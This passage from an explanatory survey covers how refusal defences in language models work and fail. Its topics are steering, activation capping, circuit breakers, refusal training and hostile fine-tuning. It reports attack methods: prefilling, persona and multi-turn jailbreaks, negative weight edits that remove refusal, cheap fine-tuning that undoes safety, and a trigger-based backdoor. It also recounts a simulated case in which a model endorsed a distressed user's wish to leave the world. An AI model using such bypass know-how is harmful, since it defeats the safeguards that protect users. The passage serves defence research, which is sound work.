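In theory, adaptive attacks should do better, because AlphaSteer does nothing when $Ph=0$, whether the request is harmful or harmless. In the two-number example, an attacker could avoid steering by finding wording that moves the activation to $(5,0)$. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) states more generally that any defence that decides whether to act by comparing one layer's activation with a harmless reference cannot detect attacks that place the activation inside that reference. In a November 2026 revision,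 Mitra wrote that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported but do not affect this theoretical result.

The argument proves that the gap exists, but an attacker who can only send text must still find words that move the activations into it. Ordinary jailbreaks already move them partway. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) found that putting jailbreak text before a harmful request moved its activations in a middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B markedly closer to those of harmless requests. However, the paper's plot shows only the two main directions of variation, and signs of harm may survive in others. Yin, Han and Li's detector suggests that they do, because it relied on attention heads that kept responding to harmful content during a jailbreak.

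### Activation capping

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sets a limit on the activation to counter jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character with no scruples. The researchers had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour to get a direction they call the *Assistant Axis*.

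A low position on this axis means that the model has drifted from its usual character. The axis is not a refusal direction, but the two are related in practice. In Qwen 3 32B, the position after one message of role-play correlated moderately with how often the model then answered a harmful question, and activations near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

*Activation capping* stops the position from falling below a minimum $\tau$. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, then

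$$h'=h-v\cdot\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0\big).$$

With $v=(0,1)$ and $\tau=2$, capping leaves the activation $(3,4)$ unchanged and moves $(3,0)$ to $(3,2)$. Capping can therefore restore a missing signal, which amplification cannot do, without changing one that is already strong enough, as constant steering would.

Lu and colleagues capped eight late layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B. They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-play data, close to the average for normal behaviour. Across 1,100 combinations of persona jailbreaks and harmful questions, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, leaving about two fifths of them, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used the same scores to choose the layers and the cap, which may make the results look better than they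 are.

Models also drifted along the axis in conversations without an attacker, when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one simulated conversation, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. These are individual cases, but a filter for harmful requests would probably have missed them because no single message asked for anything forbidden.

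Capping addresses only harm that comes with a change of character. Lu and colleagues did not test it against other kinds of jailbreak or against an attacker who knew about the cap.

### Side effects of steering for other purposes

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, and this can accidentally weaken refusal. One use is to correct over-refusal. Goyal and Daumé tried five steering methods for this on four open-weight models with two to eight billion weights. In each case they tried to protect proper refusals, for example by including harmful requests paired with refusals.

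On Llama 3.1 8B, steering with a difference of means raised the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered from 84% to 92%. The share of plain harmful requests that it handled safely fell only from 97% to 93%. But with jailbreak text in front of the same harmful requests, steering lowered the share handled safely from 55% to 27%. Safety under jailbreaks declined for every combination of model and method, by 5 to 30 percentage points. This is probably because jailbroken requests lie close to harmless ones in the residual stream, so steering meant for the harmless ones also moves the jailbroken ones towards compliance.

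Even steering a model towards a different output format can have this effect. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 towards answering in JSON, a standard data format, and its ASR on plain harmful requests rose from 0% to 11.5%. Steering Llama 3 8B towards compliance, using only harmless instructions, raised the rate from 2% to 38.5%. The benefit was very small, since the model had wrongly refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering.

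Xiong and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, in which the attacker could send text but could not see or change the steering. One attack, which combines several persuasion techniques, succeeded 77% of the time on unsteered Llama 2, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering. The steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of the answer, where refusals usually begin. A model that has started with "Sure" or an opening bracket tends to keep answering.

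Looking for a more general explanation, Li and colleagues applied steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness to six models and measured the attack success rate (ASR) with and without two simple jailbreaks. The ASR rose by as much as 57 percentage points and fell by as much as 50, but most changes without a jailbreak were under 15 points. A trait's meaning predicted its effect poorly. For instance, models became safer when steered towards cooperating with other AIs, and also when steered towards opposing LGBTQ rights, though the second vector also made them refuse more harmless requests.

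The overlap between each vector and the refusal direction predicted the change in ASR much better. Suppose again that the refusal direction is $(0,1)$, and that the vector for some other trait is $(1,-1)$. Adding this vector to $(3,4)$ gives $(4,3)$, which lowers the refusal component from 4 to 3 even though the vector was meant to change a different trait. In five of the six models, vectors that pointed more strongly against refusal raised the ASR more under one of the jailbreaks, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95, but the smallest model did not show this pattern.

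The overlap explains only part of the change in ASR. In the example, removing it leaves the vector $(1,0)$, which turns $(3,4)$ into $(4,4)$ and doesn't change the refusal signal. But when Li and colleagues removed the overlap from their vectors, the average change in ASR shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Either refusal depends on further directions, or later layers turn the remaining part of the vector back into a change along the refusal direction. *The Rogue Scalpel* also reports evidence of other causes. Steering in a random direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%, even though a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction.

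A steered model may therefore be less safe than the original, whatever the purpose of the steering. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their safety tests, including jailbreaks, whenever they change a vector, its strength or the layers where they apply it.

### Writing the steering into the weights

Some kinds of steering are equivalent to a change of weights. Let $W$ be a matrix that writes to the residual stream, such as the last matrix in a feed-forward block, and let $z$ be its input, so that it writes $Wz$. Amplifying this output along $d$ gives

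$$Wz+a\,d\,d^\top(Wz)=(W+a\,d\,d^\top W)\,z.$$

The developer can therefore store $W'=W+a\,d\,d^\top W$ in place of $W$ and run the model as usual. With $d=(0,1)$ and $a=0.5$, $W'$ is $W$ with its second row multiplied by 1.5, so an output of $(3,4)$ becomes $(3,6)$.

To amplify everything in the stream, the developer edits every matrix that writes to it, which strengthens each contribution once. Amplifying the whole stream after every layer would instead compound the effect. With a factor of 1.5, a signal of 4 would grow to 6 and then to 9.

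Changing $W$ alone cannot add a constant offset of $2d$, because $Wz$ is zero when $z$ is zero, and constant steering must add $2d$ even then. This requires a bias term $b=2d$, so that the output is $Wz+b$, and many current models have no bias term for these matrices.

An attacker who can only send text cannot distinguish amplification applied while the model runs from the same amplification stored in the weights, because both models compute the same function. Every jailbreak therefore works equally well on both. The stored version is harder for someone with a copy of the model to remove, because they must find and reverse the edit or train against it. *Steer2Edit* also converts steering vectors into weight edits. Attackers can use the same equivalence with a negative $a$ to remove refusal from open-weight models, including some that developers have trained to resist tampering.

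### Fine-tuning an edited model

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested how long such edits last. They edited the weights of five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to suppress refusal, which lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 0.90 to 0.06. They then fine-tuned all the weights in two ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. The researchers estimate that about one in a thousand examples was a refusal, but the average refusal rate still rose back to 0.61. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model learns from scores that a second model gives its answers. After RLHF, the rate was 0.07. Glass and colleagues warn against concluding that RLHF restores refusals less than supervised fine-tuning does, because the two experiments used different data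 and settings.

To measure how much of an edit's effect survives, they define a preservation score from the refusal rate $R$ before the edit, after the edit and after fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{P}=\frac{R_{\text{base}}-R_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{R_{\text{base}}-R_{\text{edited}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the whole effect remains and 0 that none does. For Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning,

$$\mathcal{P}=\frac{0.96-0.51}{0.96-0.01}=0.47,$$

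so a little less than half the effect was left. The other scores ranged from 0.56 for Llama 3 8B to −0.04 for SOLAR 10.7B, which refused slightly more than before the edit.

Fine-tuning left the edit almost entirely in place, even though the models started refusing again. Glass and colleagues compared how strongly the edited matrices wrote along the steering direction at each stage. On average over all 20 runs, including some that steered for shorter answers, fine-tuning restored only 0.4% of what the edit had changed. Even for refusal steering after supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 1.0%. The refusals must have returned through some other mechanism, which the researchers did not trace. Developers therefore have to test the model's behaviour after fine-tuning, because the edit can still be in place but no longer work.

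This experiment removed refusal, whereas a safety edit would strengthen it, so we can only infer how durable a safety edit would be. The runs that steered for shorter answers resemble a safety edit in one respect, because they amplified a direction. The edit cut the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7, and the length was 68.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 59.4 after RLHF. Glass and colleagues think the effect lasted better because little in the data opposed it, though it disappeared completely in SOLAR. By the same reasoning, strengthened refusal would probably survive training on ordinary data that rarely involves harmful requests, but would be much less likely to survive a deliberate fine-tuning attack.

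One advantage of steering a model while it runs is that the operator can compute a new vector after fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues recommend run-time steering over a weight edit wherever the operator controls the software. These papers do not test how well an old vector, a CAST threshold or AlphaSteer's matrices would work on a fine-tuned model.

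## Circuit breakers, which train weights to disrupt harmful activations

A developer can train the weights until harmful text produces different activations, instead of computing a weight edit from a steering vector. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method as *representation rerouting*. Training changes the weights through LoRA matrices, but the loss depends only on the residual stream, not on the words the model writes.

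Ordinary safety training mainly makes refusals more likely, so if an attacker gets a model past the refusal, it can still write the harmful answer. A *circuit breaker* should stop the model even then, because it removes the activations the model needs to continue. In practice, the model often starts to comply and then produces gibberish.

### Two losses on the residual stream

Training uses two sets of text. One holds harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a model that had no safeguards. The other, the *retain set*, holds ordinary conversations. Each text goes through a frozen copy of the original model and through the model in training. Let $h$ be an activation in the original and $h'$ the activation at the same layer and token in the new model. For harmful text, the loss is the cosine of the angle between them, cut off at zero:

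$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}\right).$$

At the start the two models are identical, so the cosine is 1. If $h$ is $(3,4)$, moving $h'$ to $(5,0)$ lowers the loss to 0.6. Moving it to $(4,-3)$, at a right angle to $h$, lowers the loss to 0, and training doesn't push it further.

For ordinary text, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

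$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\lVert h-h'\rVert.$$

With $T$ training steps in all, the total loss at step $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

Training therefore begins with all the weight on harmful text and ends with equal weight on both.

In Llama 3 8B, Zou and colleagues measured the losses at layers 10 and 20 and put LoRA matrices in every layer up to 20, because later layers cannot affect the residual stream at those points. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU. The layers above 20 keep their original weights but receive activations unlike those they were trained on, which probably explains the gibberish.

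Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so a harmful request in the training text may trigger refusal instead of the activations behind a harmful answer. To elicit those activations, Zou and colleagues included harmful answers without the requests. This lowered the average attack success rate in six tests from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also put examples of refusal in the retain set so that the model would keep refusing as before.

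### The claims of 2024

Zou and colleagues tested the finished model on HarmBench with plain requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which they had used in training. The table shows some results for Llama 3 8B.

| Test | Access the attacker needs | Original ASR | ASR with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Text | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | Text | 18.7% | 7.5% |
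| Translation into six languages | Text | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Forced opening of the reply | Control of the reply's first words | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised string of tokens | Weights | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Optimised input embeddings | Weights | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering against refusal | Weights | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The reported side effects were small. The MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and the share of ordinary user requests that the model refused or answered incoherently rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. On Mistral 7B, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%.

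The same paper compares circuit breakers with a safety prompt on a Llama 3 agent that can call software tools. When the attacker forced the reply to begin with a tool's name, the agent carried out 82% of harmful requests without a defence, 78% with the prompt and 14% with circuit breakers. This fits the view that deeper interventions are harder to bypass, although writing a prompt takes far less effort than building a training set.

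Zou and colleagues also tested monitoring the activations without changing the weights. A small classifier checked the activations at every token of the answer and stopped the model if it detected harm. Across five tests, this cut Llama's average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%. Circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%, with about the same rate of false alarms. Monitoring therefore gave most of the benefit without retraining, at least against attackers who did not know about the classifier.

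### Attacks on the embeddings and the contrastive variant

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported a 100% attack success rate on both released models, using an adaptive version of the optimised embedding attack, about a month after the original figure was published. The attack requires access to the weights. Someone with that access could just as well download the original Llama 3 or try to fine-tune the protection away, and Hossain and colleagues found that defences of this general kind mostly fail under tampering. Embedding attacks are still useful to researchers as a stress test.

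In June 2025, Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, proposed a variant meant to withstand them better. They point out that the rerouting loss moves harmful activations away from their old positions but gives them no new place to go, and that neither loss keeps harmful and ordinary activations apart in the new model. Contrastive representation learning (CRL) does both. Let $\bar h'$ be the average of the new harmful activations in a training batch, $d$ a measure of distance, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ fixed margins. The losses for harmful and ordinary text are

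$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}=\max\big(0,\;d(h',\bar h')-d(h',h)+m_1\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}=\max\big(0,\;d(h',h)-d(h',\bar h')+m_2\big).$$

The loss for harmful text reaches zero when the new activation is at least $m_1$ closer to the harmful average than to its original value. For ordinary text, the loss instead keeps the activation near its original value and away from the harmful average. A third term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to what they were.

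A stronger version adds adversarial training. A small module inserted between two layers learns to make the model give harmful answers, and the defence then trains on the resulting activations.

Simko and colleagues attacked each model's embeddings with six settings for each of 41 harmful requests. They used two judges, HarmBench's own classifier and a model trained to give StrongREJECT scores, with a score above 0.5 counting as a success. "Best of six" means a request counts as broken if any setting worked. RepBend is another descendant of circuit breakers.

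| Llama 3 8B | Best of six, HarmBench judge | Best of six, StrongREJECT | Range over single settings, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 90.2% | 24.4% to 73.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 90.2% | 29.3% | 0% to 12.2% |
| RepBend | 73.2% | 39.0% | 2.4% to 19.5% |
| CRL | 65.9% | 12.2% | 0% to 9.8% |
| CRL with adversarial training | 75.6% | 4.9% | 0% to 2.4% |

The attack's settings can change which defence looks better, so testing only one setting can give a misleading ranking. With one setting, the StrongREJECT attack success rate was 12% for circuit breakers and 2% for RepBend. With another, it was 2% for circuit breakers and 20% for RepBend. Different settings also broke different requests. When a request counts as broken if any of the six settings broke it, the success rate against circuit breakers is more than twice the highest rate for any single setting.

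The choice of judge matters as much. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge often scores an answer on its opening words, even when the rest is nonsense. That is a serious flaw for testing this family of defences, because a working circuit breaker produces answers that begin helpfully and then collapse. On Mistral 7B, the two judges rank the defences differently. The HarmBench judge gives circuit breakers a lower ASR than CRL (85.4% against 97.6%), while StrongREJECT gives CRL the lower ASR (34.1% against 41.5%).

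CRL seems to work better than circuit breakers on Llama. Against a strong search for adversarial strings, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% according to both judges, while circuit breakers left it at 13.8% according to HarmBench's judge. Part of the gain may come from the data, since Simko and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples, including jailbreaks. To check this, they trained on the same data with a loss much like that of circuit breakers. The best-of-six StrongREJECT ASR was 22.0%, between the results for the two methods. With 41 requests, though, the gap between 12.2% and 4.9% is three requests.

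### Conversations of several turns

All of these tests use a single message. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and that limit mattered. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), expert testers attacked four defences over several turns in an ordinary chat window. They got past circuit breakers, among other defences, and succeeded far more often than six automated attacks did.

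In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) investigated why multi-turn jailbreaks work. They studied Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful request in small steps, building on the model's own replies. They had another language model make 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time on Llama 3 8B and 54.2% on the version with circuit breakers.

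The change from the undefended model is a better guide than the raw success rates, 54.2% here and 3.8% in the original paper, because the requests, the judge and the number of tries all differ. Circuit breakers removed about 90% of successes in the single-turn tests and about 16% here. The 16% is also rough. Success rates for single goals ranged from 7.1% to 94.4%, but 20 attempts cannot produce a rate of 7.1%, so the overall figures probably leave some attempts out. The automated judge also made mistakes, and Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks by hand for their closer analysis.

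For each of these five conversations they held the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model could see. They had trained a classifier $c$ to tell activations on Zou and colleagues' harmful examples (1) from those on the retain set (0), and on new single-turn examples it was right 99.9% of the time. If $A$ is the set of tokens in the final answer, the share that looks harmful when the model sees only the last $k$ exchanges is

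$$H(k)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}c\big(h'(t\mid\text{last }k\text{ exchanges})\big).$$

This share tended to fall as $k$ grew, even though the wording of the answer was identical in every case. In four of the five conversations it dropped sharply once the context included one earlier exchange, and with the whole conversation included, most of the answer looked harmless. The share rose again when a blunt request for the same thing replaced the conversation.

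Turn-taking did not cause the drift, since pasting the whole conversation into a single user message hardly changed the results. Hiding the model's earlier replies made the answer look more harmful in some conversations and little different in others. The undefended Llama 3 showed the same drift, so circuit-breaker training neither created the weakness nor repaired it.

Five conversations with one kind of attack are a small sample. Bullwinkel and colleagues also concede that their classifier may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness between its training examples and these conversations. Either way, the activations that the training would have had to change differed from those the training examples produced.

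### What carried over from the training examples

Zou and colleagues argued that the method need not anticipate particular attacks, because the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". If so, training on a modest set of harmful answers would cover every way of eliciting them. The multi-turn result is strong evidence against this independence, since the same answer had different activations depending on what came before it.

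The two training losses may explain why this defeats the defence. One changes the activations that harmful examples produce, and the other, the retain loss, preserves those that ordinary text produces. If a harmful answer in a long, mild conversation produces activations similar to those of ordinary text, the retain loss has in effect trained the model to preserve them.

Training on short harmful requests and their answers also protected models against attacks that used optimised strings, forced response openings or translation. Protection extended less evenly to new subjects. When Zou and colleagues trained Llama on one category of harm at a time, protection was strong within that category, but elsewhere it depended on how similar the test requests were to the training examples. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected against other categories better than training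 on cybercrime did.

Simko and colleagues tried to measure this kind of generalisation without running attacks. They translated harmful texts into five languages or scrambled their capital letters, then compared how far training had shifted the activations for the altered and original texts. A ratio of 1 means that training shifted both equally. They took the lowest ratio for each text across the alterations. When shifts were measured by angle, these lowest ratios averaged 0.49 for circuit breakers and 0.66 for CRL. Scrambled capitals weakened the shift in circuit breakers more than any translation did. They did not test multi-turn conversations, so nobody has shown that CRL's better ratio helps there.

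X-Boundary, a relative of circuit breakers, designs its training for long conversations, but 18.1% of attempts using *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, still succeeded against it on Llama 3.1 8B. Those attacks were not adapted to X-Boundary, whereas Nasr and colleagues broke circuit breakers with attacks adapted to them.

### The released model and a retrained one

Claims about capability loss need the same care. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested Zou and colleagues' released circuit-breaker model on MT-Bench and found that it scored 0.76 points higher than the original Llama 3 8B. Safety training rarely makes a model better at conversation, so they trained a second model with the official recipe, and it scored 0.18 points lower than the original.

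| | Original Llama 3 | Released model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in MT-Bench score | | +0.76 | −0.18 |
| Answers that run on into invented turns | 0 of 160 | 120 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Answers cut off mid-sentence by the length limit | 36 of 160 | 140 of 160 | 34 of 160 |
| Average length of the first answer, in characters | 1,385 | 2,192 | 1,340 |

The cause appears to be a setting in the software that comes with the released model, which specifies the wrong end-of-answer marker. The model also seems never to have learned to stop where it should. After finishing its reply, it writes both sides of a made-up conversation. The judge, Llama 3 8B, treated the extra length as thoroughness. In one coding task, the two models wrote the same solution, but the judge gave the released one 9 out of 10 and the original 5.

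Neither number reliably measures how circuit breakers affect performance. The gain of 0.76 comes from a packaging error and a judge that gives long answers higher scores, and in Zou and colleagues' own evaluation the score fell by 0.05. The loss of 0.18 comes from one training run and 80 questions, so some of it could be chance. A published checkpoint's results depend on the method, but also on its random seed, its software settings and any mistakes its makers made. Simko and colleagues also compared CRL with the released checkpoints, which is normal practice. Separating the method's effect from the quirks of one checkpoint would require training with it several times and reporting the length of the answers along with their scores.

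MT-Bench also did not detect a much larger problem. When Wertheizer and colleagues gave the retrained model harmless requests that sound harmful, from a test called OR-Bench, 77.1% of its answers were gibberish. Because gibberish does not count as refusal, the model's refusal rate had fallen by 48.6 points, a large improvement by the usual measure of over-refusal. For Mistral, the paper gives two figures for gibberish, 22.1% and 83.1%.

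Zou and colleagues, who counted incoherent answers as refusals, found a refusal rate of only 6.2%, but they tested everyday requests. The damage probably falls mainly on harmless requests that resemble the harmful training examples, which are the hardest for a model to distinguish from harmful ones.

Wertheizer and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which also trains LoRA matrices to move harmful activations, and they report that it produced no gibberish on five models. Their results for CRL are hard to reconcile with those of its inventors, Simko and colleagues, who found that CRL left Mistral's accuracy on MMLU within 0.1 points of the original. Wertheizer and colleagues recorded a fall of 32.3 points and found that 33.6% of answers to the harmless OR-Bench requests were garbled. The gap could be due to a failed training run, or CRL may work only with carefully chosen settings.

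## Refusal training in the weights

When researchers add steering vectors or circuit breakers to a model, its developers have nearly always trained it to refuse already, by fine-tuning its weights on examples of how to respond to harmful requests. Users may still get past this refusal training, and anyone who can fine-tune the model may undo it, sometimes without meaning to.

### Imitation and preference

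*Supervised refusal training* pairs each harmful request $x$ with a refusal $y^+$ and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make that refusal more likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x).$$

*Preference training* also uses an answer $y^-$ that the model should not give. A common version, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy $p_0$ from before the training:

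$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the loss falls to 0.22 (with $\beta=1$).

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) examines what refusal training changes inside a model. The researchers built an artificial language in which each input combines an operation with an object. Often only the combination is unsafe, as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". They trained small transformers on this language and ran similar tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3. Supervised training and DPO both made small changes to the feed-forward weights that acted mainly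 on unsafe inputs. Jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, so the weight changes had little effect on them. Goyal and Daumé's measurements on Qwen 2.5 fit this account.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three kinds of refusal training on three pre-trained models: plain supervised training, supervised training on examples that include reasoning about the request before the decision, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no frozen copy of the model. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak (2,000 adversarial prompts), the ASR on StrongREJECT requests in seven styles, and the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused.

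| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5%, 65.5%, 6.0% | 59.1%, 72.1%, 0.4% | 51.2%, 33.3%, 17.2% |
| Supervised | 47.8%, 34.3%, 59.6% | 44.2%, 31.0%, 36.0% | 35.3%, 7.4%, 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3%, 6.7%, 42.8% | 38.6%, 7.9%, 0.8% | 36.6%, 4.3%, 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8%, 1.2%, 34.4% | 3.4%, 0.0%, 31.6% | 18.8%, 3.8%, 32.0% |

After plain supervised training, Llama refused most of the harmless requests and still complied with nearly half of the WildJailbreak prompts. ORPO looks much stronger, but part of its advantage may come from its training data. It used 11,179 prompts drawn from a safety dataset, while the two supervised versions used 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were harmless. Llama also scored lower on general knowledge after ORPO, answering 28.5% of a 200-question MMLU sample correctly, compared with 35.5% after plain supervised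 training.

### Refusals a few tokens deep

In 2024 two studies offered explanations of why refusal training is so brittle. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, located the problem in the opening of the answer. The probability of a harmful answer $y$ is a product:

$$p(y\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\;p(y_2,y_3,\dots\mid x,y_1).$$

Training can make the whole answer unlikely by reducing only the first factor. If that factor falls from 0.5 to 0.001 while the second stays at 0.8, the probability of the answer falls from 0.4 to 0.0008. But once the first token is in place, however it got there, the rest still follows with probability 0.8.

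Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the token-by-token predictions of chat models and their pre-trained versions on harmful answers. The predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Forcing replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% even in the pre-trained Llama 2, which had no safety training. Hahm and colleagues' prefix guard later used the same effect.

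The shortcut comes from the usual training data. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening, so it never learns to recover from one. Attackers can exploit this by *prefilling*, or writing the first words of the reply themselves. Prefilling succeeded against the Llama 2 chat model in 42% to 57% of cases, depending on how much of the reply the attacker wrote.

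As a repair, Qi, Panda and colleagues trained the model on deliberately incoherent examples that start with part of a harmful answer $h$ and then switch to a refusal $r$. With $k$ as the number of harmful tokens before the switch, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid x,h_1,\dots,h_k)\big]+0.8\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

$k$ is zero half the time and otherwise a random number up to 100. After this training, prefilling succeeded at most 4.5% of the time. The ASR of optimised strings on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, while the model's win rate in general conversation fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, the strings were optimised to produce an agreeable opening, and the repaired model's behaviour no longer depends on that opening. An attacker who optimised for a longer stretch of the answer might do better.

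Later work supports and refines the diagnosis. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models on preference pairs in stages and measured how strongly training suppressed each token of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard DPO, and the models also resisted prefilling better. Training can therefore suppress unsafe tokens later in the answer without artificial examples that switch to a refusal partway through.

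*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still recognise harmful text as they write it, although they fail to act on it. The experiment took a half-finished answer and inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The residual stream at that marker clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation grew clearer as the answer got longer. The residual stream at the generated words gave a much weaker signal. Shallow alignment thus seems to be a fault in how the model responds to harm rather than in its ability to recognise it.

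### Safety-critical weights

The other 2024 explanation concerns where refusal sits in the network. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, estimated how much the loss on a set of refusals would change if they set a single weight $W_{ij}$ to zero:

$$I(W_{ij})=\mathbb{E}\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

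Wei and colleagues computed the same score on ordinary tasks, then kept the weights that ranked high for refusal but not for those tasks. Removing this set, less than 3% of the weights, made Llama 2 comply with nearly every harmful request, while its average accuracy on six tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Without this filter, removing the weights that scored high for refusal cut accuracy to about 35%. In a similar analysis of weight matrices, they found that about 2.5% of the ranks, or independent directions, were critical to safety. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so some of these answers may be poor-quality text from a damaged model.

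Freezing the few weights that safety depends on did little to protect it during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues froze the most safety-relevant weights and fine-tuned the rest on 100 ordinary instructions. The ASR was 94% with nothing frozen and 89% with two thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the old mechanism. Lee and colleagues' later experiment, in which an attack succeeded with more than half of Llama 3.1's layers frozen, fits that explanation.

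More recent work has traced refusal to even smaller parts of the model. SafeSeek ended most of Llama 3.1's refusals by removing 0.32% of its neurons, and Nguyen, Dras and Naseem cite work by Kazemi and colleagues (2026) in which changing a single neuron was enough to bypass refusal. In Nguyen, Dras and Naseem's own measurements, how concentrated refusal was depended on both the training method and the model. In Llama, one attention head had an especially large effect against refusal after plain supervised training, and that effect was less than half as strong after ORPO. In Gemma, both methods spread refusal fairly evenly over the components tested.

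Distributing refusal evenly did not guarantee robustness. Gemma's attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 44.2% after supervised training and 3.4% after ORPO, although refusal was distributed in both cases. This weakens the case that concentrated refusal is the main cause of brittleness, though a comparison of three models cannot settle the question.

### Hostile fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo refusal training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public service for less than 20 cents. The share of harmful requests whose responses were rated most harmful rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with 50.

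Screening the uploaded data did not solve the problem. After fine-tuning on ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught it to put obedience first, GPT-3.5 gave the most harmful kind of answer to 87.3% of test requests. None of the moderation tools that Qi, Zeng and colleagues tried flagged those examples. Testing the finished model can also miss the harm. A version trained to misbehave only when a hidden trigger appeared gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% of those with the trigger. OpenAI may have changed its checks since, but TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, shows that newer open-weight models remain easy to tamper with.

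Shallow alignment helps explain the speed of these attacks. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens of the answer, and six small updates raised the ASR from 1.5% to 87.9%. A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can choose a loss that protects those tokens:

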